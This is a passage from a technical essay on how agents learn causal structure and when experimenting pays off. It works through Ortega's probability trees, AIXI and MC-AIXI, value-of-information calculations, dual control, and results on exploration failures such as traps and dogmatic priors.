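Ortega puts both hypotheses into one probability tree. The tree first branches on which hypothesis is true. In the "green causes red" half, it then branches on whether the green light is on, and finally on whether the red light is on. In the "red causes green" half, the order of the lights is reversed. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities along it. In each half of the tree, the path with both lights on has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16, so seeing both lights on leaves the hypotheses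 equally likely.

An ordinary causal graph has fixed arrows, so the direction of an arrow cannot be one of the graph's own variables. In the tree, the order of the forks can differ from branch to branch, so an agent can assign probabilities to causal structures as it would to any other uncertain fact. The forks follow causal order, which may differ from the order in which the agent sees the lights.

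Turning the green light on gives "on" a probability of 1 at every fork in the tree that determines the green light. If green causes red, these forks come before the red light is determined, so the intervention affects it. If red causes green, the red light has already been determined and doesn't change. The probability that the red light is on after the intervention is therefore 3/4 if green causes red and 1/2 if red causes green. Seeing it on raises the probability that green causes red from 1/2 to 3/5, while seeing it off lowers that probability to 1/3. The expected information gain is about 0.05 bits, roughly a sixth of the gain with the coins, because the noise makes the two predictions more alike.

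Ortega also argues that interventions produce causal knowledge only when the agent has prior constraints on its hypotheses. He cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's phrase "no causes in, no causes out". The coin example relied on such a constraint, since it assumed that one coin causes the other. A third possibility is that a hidden cause sets both:

| Action and result | X causes Y | Y causes X | A hidden cause sets both |
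|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, and both show 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set X to 1, and Y shows 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set Y to 1, and X shows 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

With this third hypothesis included, setting X to 1 and seeing Y = 0 no longer proves that Y causes X. It rules out that X causes Y and leaves the other two hypotheses equally likely.

Constraints also let an agent apply what it has learned to things it has never touched. Ortega connects the lights to a second device with a green and a red spinner, and assumes that green causes red in both devices or red causes green in both. The experiment with the lights then makes it 60 per cent likely that the green spinner controls the red one. If the agent treats the two devices as unrelated, it learns nothing about the spinners from the experiment.

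The constraint does not have to be absolute. An agent that begins 80 per cent sure that the devices work in the same direction would end up 56 per cent sure about the spinners. Ortega leaves open where such constraints come from.

### How AIXI manages without a causal graph

AIXI can learn how its actions affect its percepts without a causal graph or a probability tree of this kind, because its hypotheses are programs that take actions as inputs.

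In the coin problem, suppose the agent can watch, set X or set Y. One program tosses X and copies the result to Y, and another tosses Y and copies it to X. In both, the agent's action can override either value. The two programs produce percepts with the same probabilities when the agent watches, but not when it sets X. If AIXI sets X to 1 and sees Y = 1, its ordinary update changes the weights of the programs from equal to two to one in favor of the first. A program's responses to the possible actions contain the information that an arrow in a causal diagram would express.

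This knowledge covers only the actions AIXI can take. If it can never set either coin, the two programs give the same probabilities whatever it does. No experience could then tell them apart, but no plan would depend on which is true.

AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, which is where its constraints come from. A program that applies one rule to both of Ortega's devices can be shorter than one with a separate rule for each, so AIXI would tend to extrapolate from the lights to the spinners while still giving some weight to the alternatives.

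### Learning to experiment from recordings

Pearl argued in 2018 that machine learning based on statistics alone is confined to the level of seeing and cannot reason about actions or experiments. If so, a learner trained only on recordings should be unable to discover causes even once it can act. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They compare their agent to someone who learns to be a scientist from a textbook about past experiments and then has to run new ones.

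The main environment had five variables, A to E, connected by a causal graph that changed in every episode. In the first phase of an episode, the agent had five steps in which to set variables to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. In the second phase, it received a target variable and had to intervene to make its value as high as possible.

The training data came from an expert program, which set each variable once, worked out the structure and then chose the best intervention. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions, and took none of its own during training. D did not influence E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 graph structures in the training data, although the two could be correlated through other variables. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the agent had to discover this by experiment.

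The agents earned close to the maximum reward on these new structures. Simpler strategies could also have earned some reward, so the researchers compared the agents' choices with those of several such strategies, including repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value of E and relying on correlations. The agents' choices matched the expert's much more closely than those of any simpler strategy tested.

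Performance fell sharply when the researchers replaced the experimental phase, in both training and testing, with one in which the agent could only watch the variables. Watching was still better than having no first phase. The agents also generalised less well when their training data was less varied, with 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, and they did poorly with 195.

The agents could also adapt their experiments to a limited extent. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that were relevant in that episode. The agents learned to test each marked variable once and ignore the rest, even when that combination of marked variables had never appeared in training.

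Lampinen and colleagues also give a formal argument for why this can work. The argument assumes a finite number of variables with no causal loops among them, and an agent that can see and set every variable. It also assumes recordings of an expert who, across many different structures, experiments on every variable and then uses the results to reach a goal. An agent that copies the expert's experiments will get all the information it needs about a new structure, so nothing in principle prevents it from then acting well to reach the goal. The argument does not prove that training will produce an agent that uses new results correctly. The evidence for that comes from experiments on small artificial systems.

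The setting also lacks the hidden common cause behind self-delusion. The expert did not know the graph when it began to experiment, and it based its later choices on results that the recording includes. Its actions therefore reflected no private information that the agent might wrongly infer from its own actions. This is why the finding is consistent with the warning by Ortega and colleagues that demonstrations alone are not enough in general. The demonstrator in their box problem did have private information, because it knew where the prize was.

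Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, on a simple game. The model had to find out by experiment whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It saw four example games in which only two of these properties mattered, then played a game in which the third one did. It generalised to the new property only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

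The agents learned from the recordings how to investigate causes, and they learned how each new graph worked from their own experiments. These results refute the claim that passive training cannot teach a learner how to investigate, but they do not show that an agent can discover a new causal structure without intervening.

### What capable agents must have learned

Later researchers asked what an agent must have learned if it performs well, however it was trained. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, so it can never become trapped.

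The agent receives goals such as reaching one state and then another. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps of this kind in its longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine an estimate $\hat p$ of every transition probability $p$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

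$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When the transition probability is 0.3 and the agent has $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and at most about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,000.

In the proof, the estimate comes from giving the agent a choice between two goals. One is that the action leads to the chosen state at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, and the other is that it does so more than $k$ times. The agent's first move commits it to one goal. A competent agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is low and "at most $k$" when $k$ is high. The value of $k$ at which it switches shows how often the agent can expect the action to lead to that state.

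The same argument fails for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. An agent needs to know how the world responds to its actions only when its goals take several steps.

The original theorem covers only agents that do not randomise and see the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that randomise, the guaranteed accuracy is lower and $\delta$ must be below 1/2.

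The theorem does not depend on how the agent obtained its data. Richens and colleagues tested it by training agents on recordings of random actions in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer recordings could reach deeper goals, and the researchers could extract more accurate transition probabilities from those agents. Because the recordings contained interventions, the agents could learn how their environment responds to actions without choosing any of the recorded actions themselves.

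The theorem also leaves out some causal facts. Transition probabilities generally do not determine the direction of causation between two variables that change at the same time, like the two coins. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing this direction, since its actions have the same effects either way.

The direction of causation does matter if someone else may change the environment. Suppose an agent bets on Y and knows that another person has set X to 1. It should be certain that Y = 1 if X causes Y, but should treat the bet as a coin toss if Y causes X. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, for almost all the decision problems they consider, the choices of an agent that responds optimally to a large enough set of such changes determine the causal graph and its probabilities.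 If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices determine an approximate version. The proof covers single decisions that do not affect the environment, so it does not apply directly to an agent that acts over many steps.

### Recorded experiments, one's own experiments and the choice of the next one

Three conditions contribute different things to learning: the data contain interventions, the learner made those interventions itself, and the learner can choose the next one. Discussions of passive learning often do not distinguish them.

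Interventions separate hypotheses that predict the same observations, no matter who intervenes. If only the two original hypotheses about the coins are possible, a note that someone set X to 1 and Y then showed 0 proves to any reader that Y causes X. Lampinen and colleagues make this point about scientific papers, whose experimental data are still interventional for someone who only reads them. A language model's training text likewise includes many reports of interventions and their results. But the reader needs to know which variable the experimenter set and whether the experimenter had private information about the outcome.

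An agent's own interventions avoid some of this uncertainty, because the agent can know what it based its choices on. They also provide data about the system in front of it. No recording could have shown the agents in the five-variable environment how a newly generated graph worked. By acting, the agent also tests the parts of its model that it relies on. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes this as self-correction, in which an agent acts on a mistaken model, sees the result and can learn from the mistake. An agent trained on another agent's recordings lacks this feedback, even if it sees the same data in the same order.

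An agent can learn by acting without freely choosing its experiments. The agents in the five-variable environment followed a fixed routine of testing every variable, which was enough to reveal the structure. Choice matters when experiments take a lot of time or resources, or when the routine leaves something out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats where to intervene as a separate problem.

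Suppose all three explanations of the coins are still possible, and an agent sets X to 1 and sees Y = 0. This rules out X causing Y. Setting X again has an expected information gain of 0 bits, because the result is equally likely under both remaining hypotheses. Setting Y has an expected gain of 0.31 bits. An agent watching a recording of a million experiments on X could never tell whether Y causes X or a hidden cause sets both, while an agent that sought information and could choose its actions would set Y next. AIXI seeks reward, so it will set Y only if that action has the highest expected total reward.

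## How planning ahead gives an experiment its value

An agent that seeks only reward may still give up some reward to run an experiment, because the result can improve its later choices. The agent plans later actions that depend on the result, and the experiment is worthwhile when the extra reward the agent expects from those actions exceeds the reward it gives up. Its designer therefore does not have to add curiosity as a separate goal.

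### A safe action and an untried one

Suppose an agent has $m$ steps left and chooses between two actions at each step. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent has never tried the other action, which has probability $p$ of being the kind that always gives 1 and otherwise always gives 0. One trial is enough to learn which kind it is. The agent can always go back to the safe action, so a failed trial loses it only the 0.5 it would have received on that step.

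An agent that never tries the second action earns $m/2$. An agent that tries it on the first step, and then keeps to whichever action is better, expects

$$p\,m+(1-p)\,\frac{m-1}{2}$$

The first term is for a trial that succeeds, after which the agent earns 1 at every step. The second is for a trial that fails, which leaves $m-1$ steps at 0.5. Subtracting $m/2$ gives the advantage of the trial:

$$\frac{p\,(m+1)-1}{2}$$

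This advantage is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $1/(m+1)$. With $p=0.1$ and nine steps left, both plans are worth 4.50. With ten steps left, the trial is worth 1.00 + 4.05 = 5.05, while taking the safe action throughout is worth 5.00. Delaying the trial does not help, because its advantage shrinks as fewer steps remain.

The advantage of 0.05 is the expected gain from the trial minus the expected loss. On the trial step, the agent expects 0.1 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.4. On each of the nine later steps, it has a 10 per cent chance of earning an extra 0.5, for a total expected gain of 0.45. Researchers call the choice between trying something new and collecting known rewards the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

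### The value of information

The value of information is the rise in expected future reward that comes from being able to act on what an action reveals. Let $b$ be a list of later actions and $R_b(e)$ the total reward the agent expects from them after percept $e$. If nothing more remains to be learned after action $a$, the value of the information it provides is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(a)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\max_b R_b(e)\;-\;\max_b\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,R_b(e)$$

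The agent chooses its later actions after seeing the percept in the first term, and before seeing it in the second. The first term is never smaller, because an agent that has seen the percept can still choose the actions it would have chosen beforehand. The two terms are equal if the same actions are best for every percept, so information that would not change any decision has no value.

For the trial with $p=0.1$ and ten steps, the first term is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.95 and the second is 4.50. The difference is 0.45, as calculated above. For other values of $p$, the information is worth $\min(p,1-p)/2$ for each later step. It is worth most when $p$ is 1/2 and nothing when the agent is already certain.

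The engineer Ronald Howard set out this theory in 1966 in *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard objected to measuring the importance of information by probabilities alone. If losing all one's money on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same number of bits.

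His main example is a company bidding for a contract. It does not know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or its competitors' lowest bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 0.281. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number before the company bids:

| What the clairvoyant reveals | Expected profit | Value of the information |
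|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.281 | |
| The company's own cost | 0.292 | 0.010 |
| The lowest competing bid | 0.563 | 0.281 |
| Both | 0.583 | 0.302 |

The competing bid has only twice the range of the company's cost, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. If the company knows the competing bid, it can decide whether it wins the contract, while knowing its own cost only helps it avoid unprofitable bids. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

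The value of clairvoyance is an upper limit on the value of any experiment. A clairvoyant who told the ten-step agent about the untried action before the first step would raise its expected total from 5.00 to 5.50. The trial provides 0.45 of this 0.50, because the agent can use the result on only nine of the ten steps.

Value in this sense depends on the horizon, unlike information gain measured in bits. The trial yields 0.47 bits however many steps remain, but on the last step the agent can no longer use the information. An agent with an added reward of 1 per bit would still run the trial on that step, since 0.10 + 0.47 is more than 0.50.

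### Three planners with the same beliefs

Consider how three planners would handle the untried action, each starting with $p=0.1$.

A myopic agent counts only the next reward. It compares 0.1 with 0.5 and takes the safe action, however many steps remain.

A planner with fixed beliefs looks all $m$ steps ahead but uses its present probabilities at every step. It expects 0.1 from the untried action on the first step and 0.1 on the second, whatever the first trial shows. In its calculation, the result of a trial never leads to a better choice, so the trial only lowers the plan's expected value by 0.4.

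A planner that foresees its own belief updates also looks $m$ steps ahead, but it works out what it would believe after each possible percept. It expects a reward of 1 from the second use of the action if the first use produced a reward, and 0 if it did not.

| Steps left | Safe action throughout | Trial first, with fixed beliefs | Trial first, with foreseen updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
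| 5 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 5.05 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 49.60 | 54.55 |

If the planner holds its beliefs fixed while planning, the trial falls short by 0.4 in every row, so it never experiments, however long its horizon. It does update on real percepts, but the safe action reveals nothing about the other one, so the probability stays at 0.1 and the agent makes the same decision at every step.

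If $p$ is above 1/2, the planner with fixed beliefs takes the untried action for its expected reward and learns about it by accident. With ten steps left, this planner and the one that foresees its updating choose differently only when $p$ is between 1/11 and 1/2.

### Dual control

Control engineers studied the same distinction in the 1960s. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called the problem dual control because a controller's actions both steer a system and reveal how it works. Santamaría and Ram describe such actions as partly "directors" and partly "investigators".

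*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) calls a controller "feedback" if it learns from past measurements but does not anticipate future ones, and "closed-loop" if it also anticipates future ones. The closed-loop controller can take into account how likely each future result is and how it would respond.

They compared five methods on a simulated system with two control steps. The controller tried to keep a quantity near zero while a constant force pushed it upwards. The controller did not know how strongly its control acted on the quantity, or even in which direction. In one of the seven simulated cases, its best estimate of the control's strength was zero.

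Four of the methods then left the control at zero on the first step, so they learned nothing about its strength. Their average cost was 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse's closed-loop method set the control to 2.40 as a probe, which reduced the cost to 18.70. The best first setting, which they found by simulating many possibilities, was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60.

In the other six cases, a simpler method that ignored future measurements did slightly better than the closed-loop method. Almost any control there revealed something about its own strength, so the simpler method gained information without planning for it. The closed-loop method was also only an approximation, and its first control was weaker than the best one in all six cases. A strong action is risky when the controller is unsure of its effect, and Bar-Shalom and Tse call the resulting tendency toward weaker controls caution. Anticipating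 future measurements can never make an exact planner do worse by its own beliefs, but it can make an approximate planner do worse, as it did here.

### The foreseen update in AIXI's formula

AIXI foresees its own updating. For two steps, its nested formula is equivalent to

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\xi(e_1\mid a_1)\Big[r_1+\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\xi(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\,r_2\Big]$$

The update enters through the last probability, $\xi(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)$, which uses the weights the agent would have after seeing the imagined first percept $e_1$. The planner with fixed beliefs uses $\xi(e_2\mid a_2)$ instead and is otherwise the same.

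The two planners assign different probabilities to the untried action paying twice in a row. AIXI's formula gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because a first payment would prove that the action always pays. The planner with fixed beliefs gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

As with the two levers, the agent can choose its second action after seeing the first percept. If it had to commit to all ten actions in advance, it would expect 0.1 from every use of the untried action and 0.5 from every use of the safe one, so it would not experiment, even with the right probabilities for whole sequences of percepts.

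AIXI makes these updates only within the calculation. Imagining a successful trial does not make it more confident that the action pays.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The same plan can also be written with the agent's beliefs as part of the state. In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that does not know those probabilities needs both the visible state and its beliefs about them to plan.

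This larger problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) cites Martin (1967) and Duff (2002) for the details. Bayes' rule determines how the agent's beliefs would change after each percept, so the agent can in principle solve the larger problem with ordinary planning methods, even though it does not know the environment.

In the example, the agent can have only three beliefs: that the untried action pays, that it does not, or that it pays with probability $p$. Let $W_n$ be the best expected total with $n$ steps left. The first belief is worth $W_n(1)=n$ and the second $W_n(0)=n/2$. For the third,

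$$W_n(p)=\max\big\{0.5+W_{n-1}(p),\;\;p\,[1+W_{n-1}(1)]+(1-p)\,W_{n-1}(0)\big\}$$

The agent starts from $W_0=0$ and works backwards from the last step. For $n=10$ and $p=0.1$, the two options have values of 5.00 and 5.05, as before.

According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the best policy for a Bayes-adaptive MDP resolves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) explains that the policy does this by giving a high value to belief states in which the agent knows how to collect reward. For example, with nine steps left, the belief state in which the agent knows that the action gives reward has a value of 9, while the one in which it is unsure has a value of 4.5.

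The policy is the best one given the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. With $p=0.01$ and ten steps left, an optimal planner never tries the second action, even if it would have given a reward of 1 every time.

### Horizon and discounting

Discounting has much the same effect as a limited number of steps. If the agent acts for ever with geometric discount $\gamma$, the trial is worth making exactly when

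$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

This is the earlier rule with $m=1/(1-\gamma)$. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to two steps, so $p$ must be above 1/3. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps, which lowers the threshold to 1/101. When $p$ is 0.1, the trial is worth running if $\gamma$ is greater than 8/9.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps after which at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of its total discount remains. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the horizon is 44 steps. Geometric discounting keeps this horizon constant, so an agent that rejects the trial once will keep rejecting it unless it learns something relevant from elsewhere.

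Some other discounts make the agent more patient as it gets older. With $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, the effective horizon grows roughly in proportion to the agent's age. For $p=0.1$, from step 9 onwards the agent does better to make the trial than never to make it. But it does best to wait until step 16 or 17, because the loss from the trial then falls on a step that counts for less.

### The cost of searching every future

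Computing AIXI's nested formula directly requires following every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. The time this takes grows as $|\mathcal A\times\mathcal X|^m$, the number of action-percept pairs raised to the power of the horizon (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*).

The safe-or-untried example has three possible pairs: the safe action with 0.5, the untried action with 1, and the untried action with 0. Ten steps therefore give at most $3^{10}=59{,}049$ paths, and twenty steps give at most about 3.5 billion. Planning over beliefs avoids this growth because there are only three beliefs and many paths lead to the same one, so the agent needs to evaluate each belief only once for each number of remaining steps.

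Most problems do not allow such a saving. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out that the set of possible beliefs is often very large or infinite, and that an agent that keeps learning may never return to an earlier belief. AIXI's mixture is also uncomputable, so even searching one step ahead would require a simpler model.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

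Veness and colleagues replaced both parts of AIXI with approximations that run on an ordinary computer. They described the result, now known as MC-AIXI, as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

MC-AIXI predicts percepts with a method called context tree weighting. Each hypothesis is a tree that predicts the next bit of a percept from at most the last $D$ bits of the history, and smaller trees receive more weight. Averaging over all the trees one by one would take time proportional to $2^{2^D}$, but context tree weighting computes the same average in time proportional to $D$.

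For planning, MC-AIXI samples possible futures instead of listing them all. The search method, $\rho$UCT, builds a tree of imagined histories. At a history $h$ that the search has already visited, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward from earlier samples, $T$ counts visits, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The second term favours actions the search has rarely sampled, and $C$ sets the strength of this preference. When the search reaches a new history, it adds that history to the tree and continues with random actions up to the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path. As the number of samples grows, the estimates converge to the values a full search would give.

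The second term encourages exploration among imagined futures, not exploration of the environment. MC-AIXI has a reason to run a real experiment because it updates its model after every imagined percept. Veness and colleagues explain that these updates reflect "the extra information an agent will have" at that point in the future. After each sampled future, the program reverses the updates so that the next sample starts from the model it learned from real experience.

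The researchers tested the agent on eight small problems and a larger one based on the video game Pac-Man. It matched or outperformed two competing learning agents in every comparison, and came close to the best possible reward on the small problems. In the Pac-Man game, the agent did not know the maze and could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

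The agent searched only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the problem. The Pac-Man game had 4 actions, with 16 bits for each observation and 8 for each reward. This allows up to $2^{26}$ combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, or about 2 × 10³¹ paths over the four steps the agent searched. The agent sampled 500 futures for each decision while it was learning.

Such a short horizon removes most of the reason to experiment. An agent that always looks four steps ahead will try the untried action only if $p$ is above 1/5, even if it acts for a million steps. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions as well. In the Pac-Man game, it acted at random almost all the time at first and about 37 per cent of the time after 100,000 steps. They acknowledged that the full Bayesian solution to exploration is intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically short.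 MC-AIXI's results show that sampling can approximate AIXI's planning over a few steps, but much of what the agent learned came from random exploration.

To test how much the tree search contributed, Veness and colleagues also replaced it with a simpler planner that estimated the value of each first action by following it with random ones. Random later actions cannot make use of what the first action reveals, so these estimates leave out the value of information. The simpler planner did about as well as the tree search on most of the small problems, which the researchers attributed to the problems requiring only modest planning.

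The main exception was Extended Tiger, in which the agent had to find out which of two doors hid a tiger. It could listen for the tiger only while sitting down, and had to stand up before it could open a door. The tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per step, while the simpler planner averaged −0.97, close to what an agent would earn by listening at every step. Because the agent had to gather information and also carry out a sequence of other actions to succeed, the result does not show how much of the difference came from the value of information alone.

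### Cheaper ways to value an experiment

Researchers have also tried to estimate the value of information without a full search. In 1999, for example, Dearden and colleagues proposed adding such an estimate to each action's expected reward. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this estimate looks only one step ahead, so it may miss much of what an action could reveal.

The original tiger problem shows how this can happen. The agent earns 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, the agent still expects to lose 6.5 points by opening the door that seems safer, so one result never justifies opening a door. If two results agree, it is 97 per cent sure which door is safe and expects to gain 6.7 points by opening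 it.

Over three steps, an agent that listens twice and then opens a door only if the results agree expects a total reward of 2.7, while an agent that only listens gets −3. An estimate that considers only one result assigns no value to listening here, although the benefit of two results together far exceeds the penalty for getting them. A planner with fixed beliefs would still do well in this problem, because it would choose listening as the action with the smallest expected loss and get the information without planning to.

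Later work still planned over beliefs but looked for better approximations. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) searches further ahead by sampling only a few of the possible branches. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* instead adds a reward that depends on how uncertain the agent is. This reward can replace a long search, but it is only a proxy for the value of information and may favour experiments whose results the agent will never use.

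Cohen and colleagues later used $\rho$UCT, MC-AIXI's search method, to approximate an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. They also review two agents, BayesExp and Inq, that seek information explicitly even though they plan with a Bayesian mixture. These agents are designed to guarantee that their behaviour approaches the best possible in every computable environment, which planning for expected reward does not guarantee.

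BayesExp explores whenever the information it expects to gain, measured in bits, exceeds a threshold that falls over time. In the safe-or-untried example, it would eventually make the trial for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not the expected reward made the trial worthwhile.

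## What an optimal planner may never find out

Unlike BayesExp, AIXI tries an action only when the expected reward justifies the trial, so it may never try some actions. The theorem about what AIXI learns allows for this because it covers only the policy the agent follows.

### Accurate predictions along one path

Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\pi$ any policy, and $\xi$ a mixture that gives $\mu$ positive weight. Leike proves that if the agent follows $\pi$, then with probability one

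$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\to 0\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

where $h_t$ is the history that $\pi$ has produced in $\mu$ up to step $t$. In other words, the agent's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn becomes accurate. This is on-policy convergence, meaning that it concerns the actions the agent actually takes. The theorem holds even if the environment contains traps, and for any discount with a finite total.

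The proof combines the policy with each environment to get two probability distributions over whole histories, $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$. The same policy chooses the actions in both, so $\xi^\pi$ still gives every history at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem then implies that the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any future event tends to zero. A value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most that amount.

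The argument holds for every policy, but only on the histories that policy produces. An agent that follows $\pi$ does not produce the histories of another policy, so its estimate for that other policy can stay wrong.

In the earlier example with a safe action and an untried one, if $p=0.1$ and the discount factor is 0.5, the agent never tries the untried action, because it would do so only if $p$ were above 1/3. It expects 0.5 per step from its own policy and gets that, so its on-policy prediction is right from the first step. Its estimate for permanently switching to the untried action stays at 0.1 per step, although the true value is either 0 or 1.

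### Trials with no way back

In that example, the agent loses only one step's reward if a trial fails. Suppose instead that the first use of the untried action permanently sets the reward for every later step, to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise. The safe action still gives 0.5.

Over $m$ steps the trial is now worth $pm$ and the safe action $m/2$, so the agent should make the trial only if $p$ is above 1/2, whatever the horizon. The value of information is zero here because the agent has no decisions left that could use what it learns.

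A single formula covers the reversible case, the irreversible case and everything in between. If a failed trial gives zero reward for $n$ steps before the agent can return to the safe action, the trial is worth making when

$$p>\frac{n}{m+n}$$

| Steps lost if the trial fails | Required $p$ with 100 steps left | Required $p$ with 1,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
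| 50 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| All of them | 50% | 50% |

A longer horizon makes an agent more willing to risk any loss of fixed length, but it makes no difference to a permanent one.

An agent that is 99 per cent sure the action is a trap therefore never tests that belief. The safe action gives 0.5 whether or not the other one is a trap, so the agent's weights stay at 99 to 1 for ever. If the belief is false, the agent earns half what it could have. But if its beliefs are well calibrated, about ninety-nine in a hundred such actions are traps.

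Traps also limit how low a regret any learning agent can guarantee. Regret is the total reward an agent misses by not having followed the best policy from the start. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's with two environments. In one, the first action decides between reward 1 for ever and reward 0 for ever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent has no evidence before it acts, so whichever action it picks, its regret after $m$ steps is $m$ in one of the environments. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is $m/2$ in both.

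### When AIXI has explored enough

AIXI can settle on a poor policy even without a permanent trap. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the case where action 1 always gives 0, and a weight of $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible $i$, counting from 0.

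At the start, action 1 has a 25 per cent chance of paying at once. Trying it on the first step, and returning to action 0 if it fails, is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent does better to explore than to take action 0 for ever. If it later tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. A further trial is then worth at most

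$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

which is less than the 0.5 available from action 0. The agent stops for good, and if action 1 starts to pay at step 200, it never finds out. The same calculation rules out further trials after any failure from step 9 onwards.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no choice of weights can prevent this kind of failure in every computable environment. Leike's account of the proof uses on-policy convergence to show that the agent fails. It involves an environment $\mu$ in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. If the agent takes the other action at step $t$, it gets zero reward until only a fraction $1/t$ of its remaining discount is left.

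AIXI must stop taking this second action in $\mu$ after some step. If it took the action infinitely often, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$ each time, which tends to zero, so by on-policy convergence its own estimate would also tend to zero. But the estimate can't tend to zero, because AIXI could always expect at least $w_\mu/2$ by taking the first action forever. This bound holds because $\mu$ gives probability 1 to every percept that occurs, so its weight never falls below its starting weight $w_\mu$.

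A second environment could match $\mu$ up to that step and then pay 1 every time the second action is taken. AIXI receives the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way and earns 1/2 forever when it could earn 1. The second environment was among AIXI's hypotheses from the start, so having a grain of truth does not help. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

### Dogmatic priors

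The proof doesn't establish how much AIXI explores before it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that with some priors, AIXI can fail to explore at all. Their theorem is about universal mixtures, which give positive weight to every environment in AIXI's class.

Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, $\xi$ any universal mixture and $\varepsilon$ any positive number. Then there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ such that, after any history $h$ whose actions all follow $\pi$ and for which $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon$, the only optimal action under $\xi'$ is $\pi(h)$.

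The construction adds one environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that $\xi$ gives them. After the first departure from $\pi$, it pays 0 for ever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

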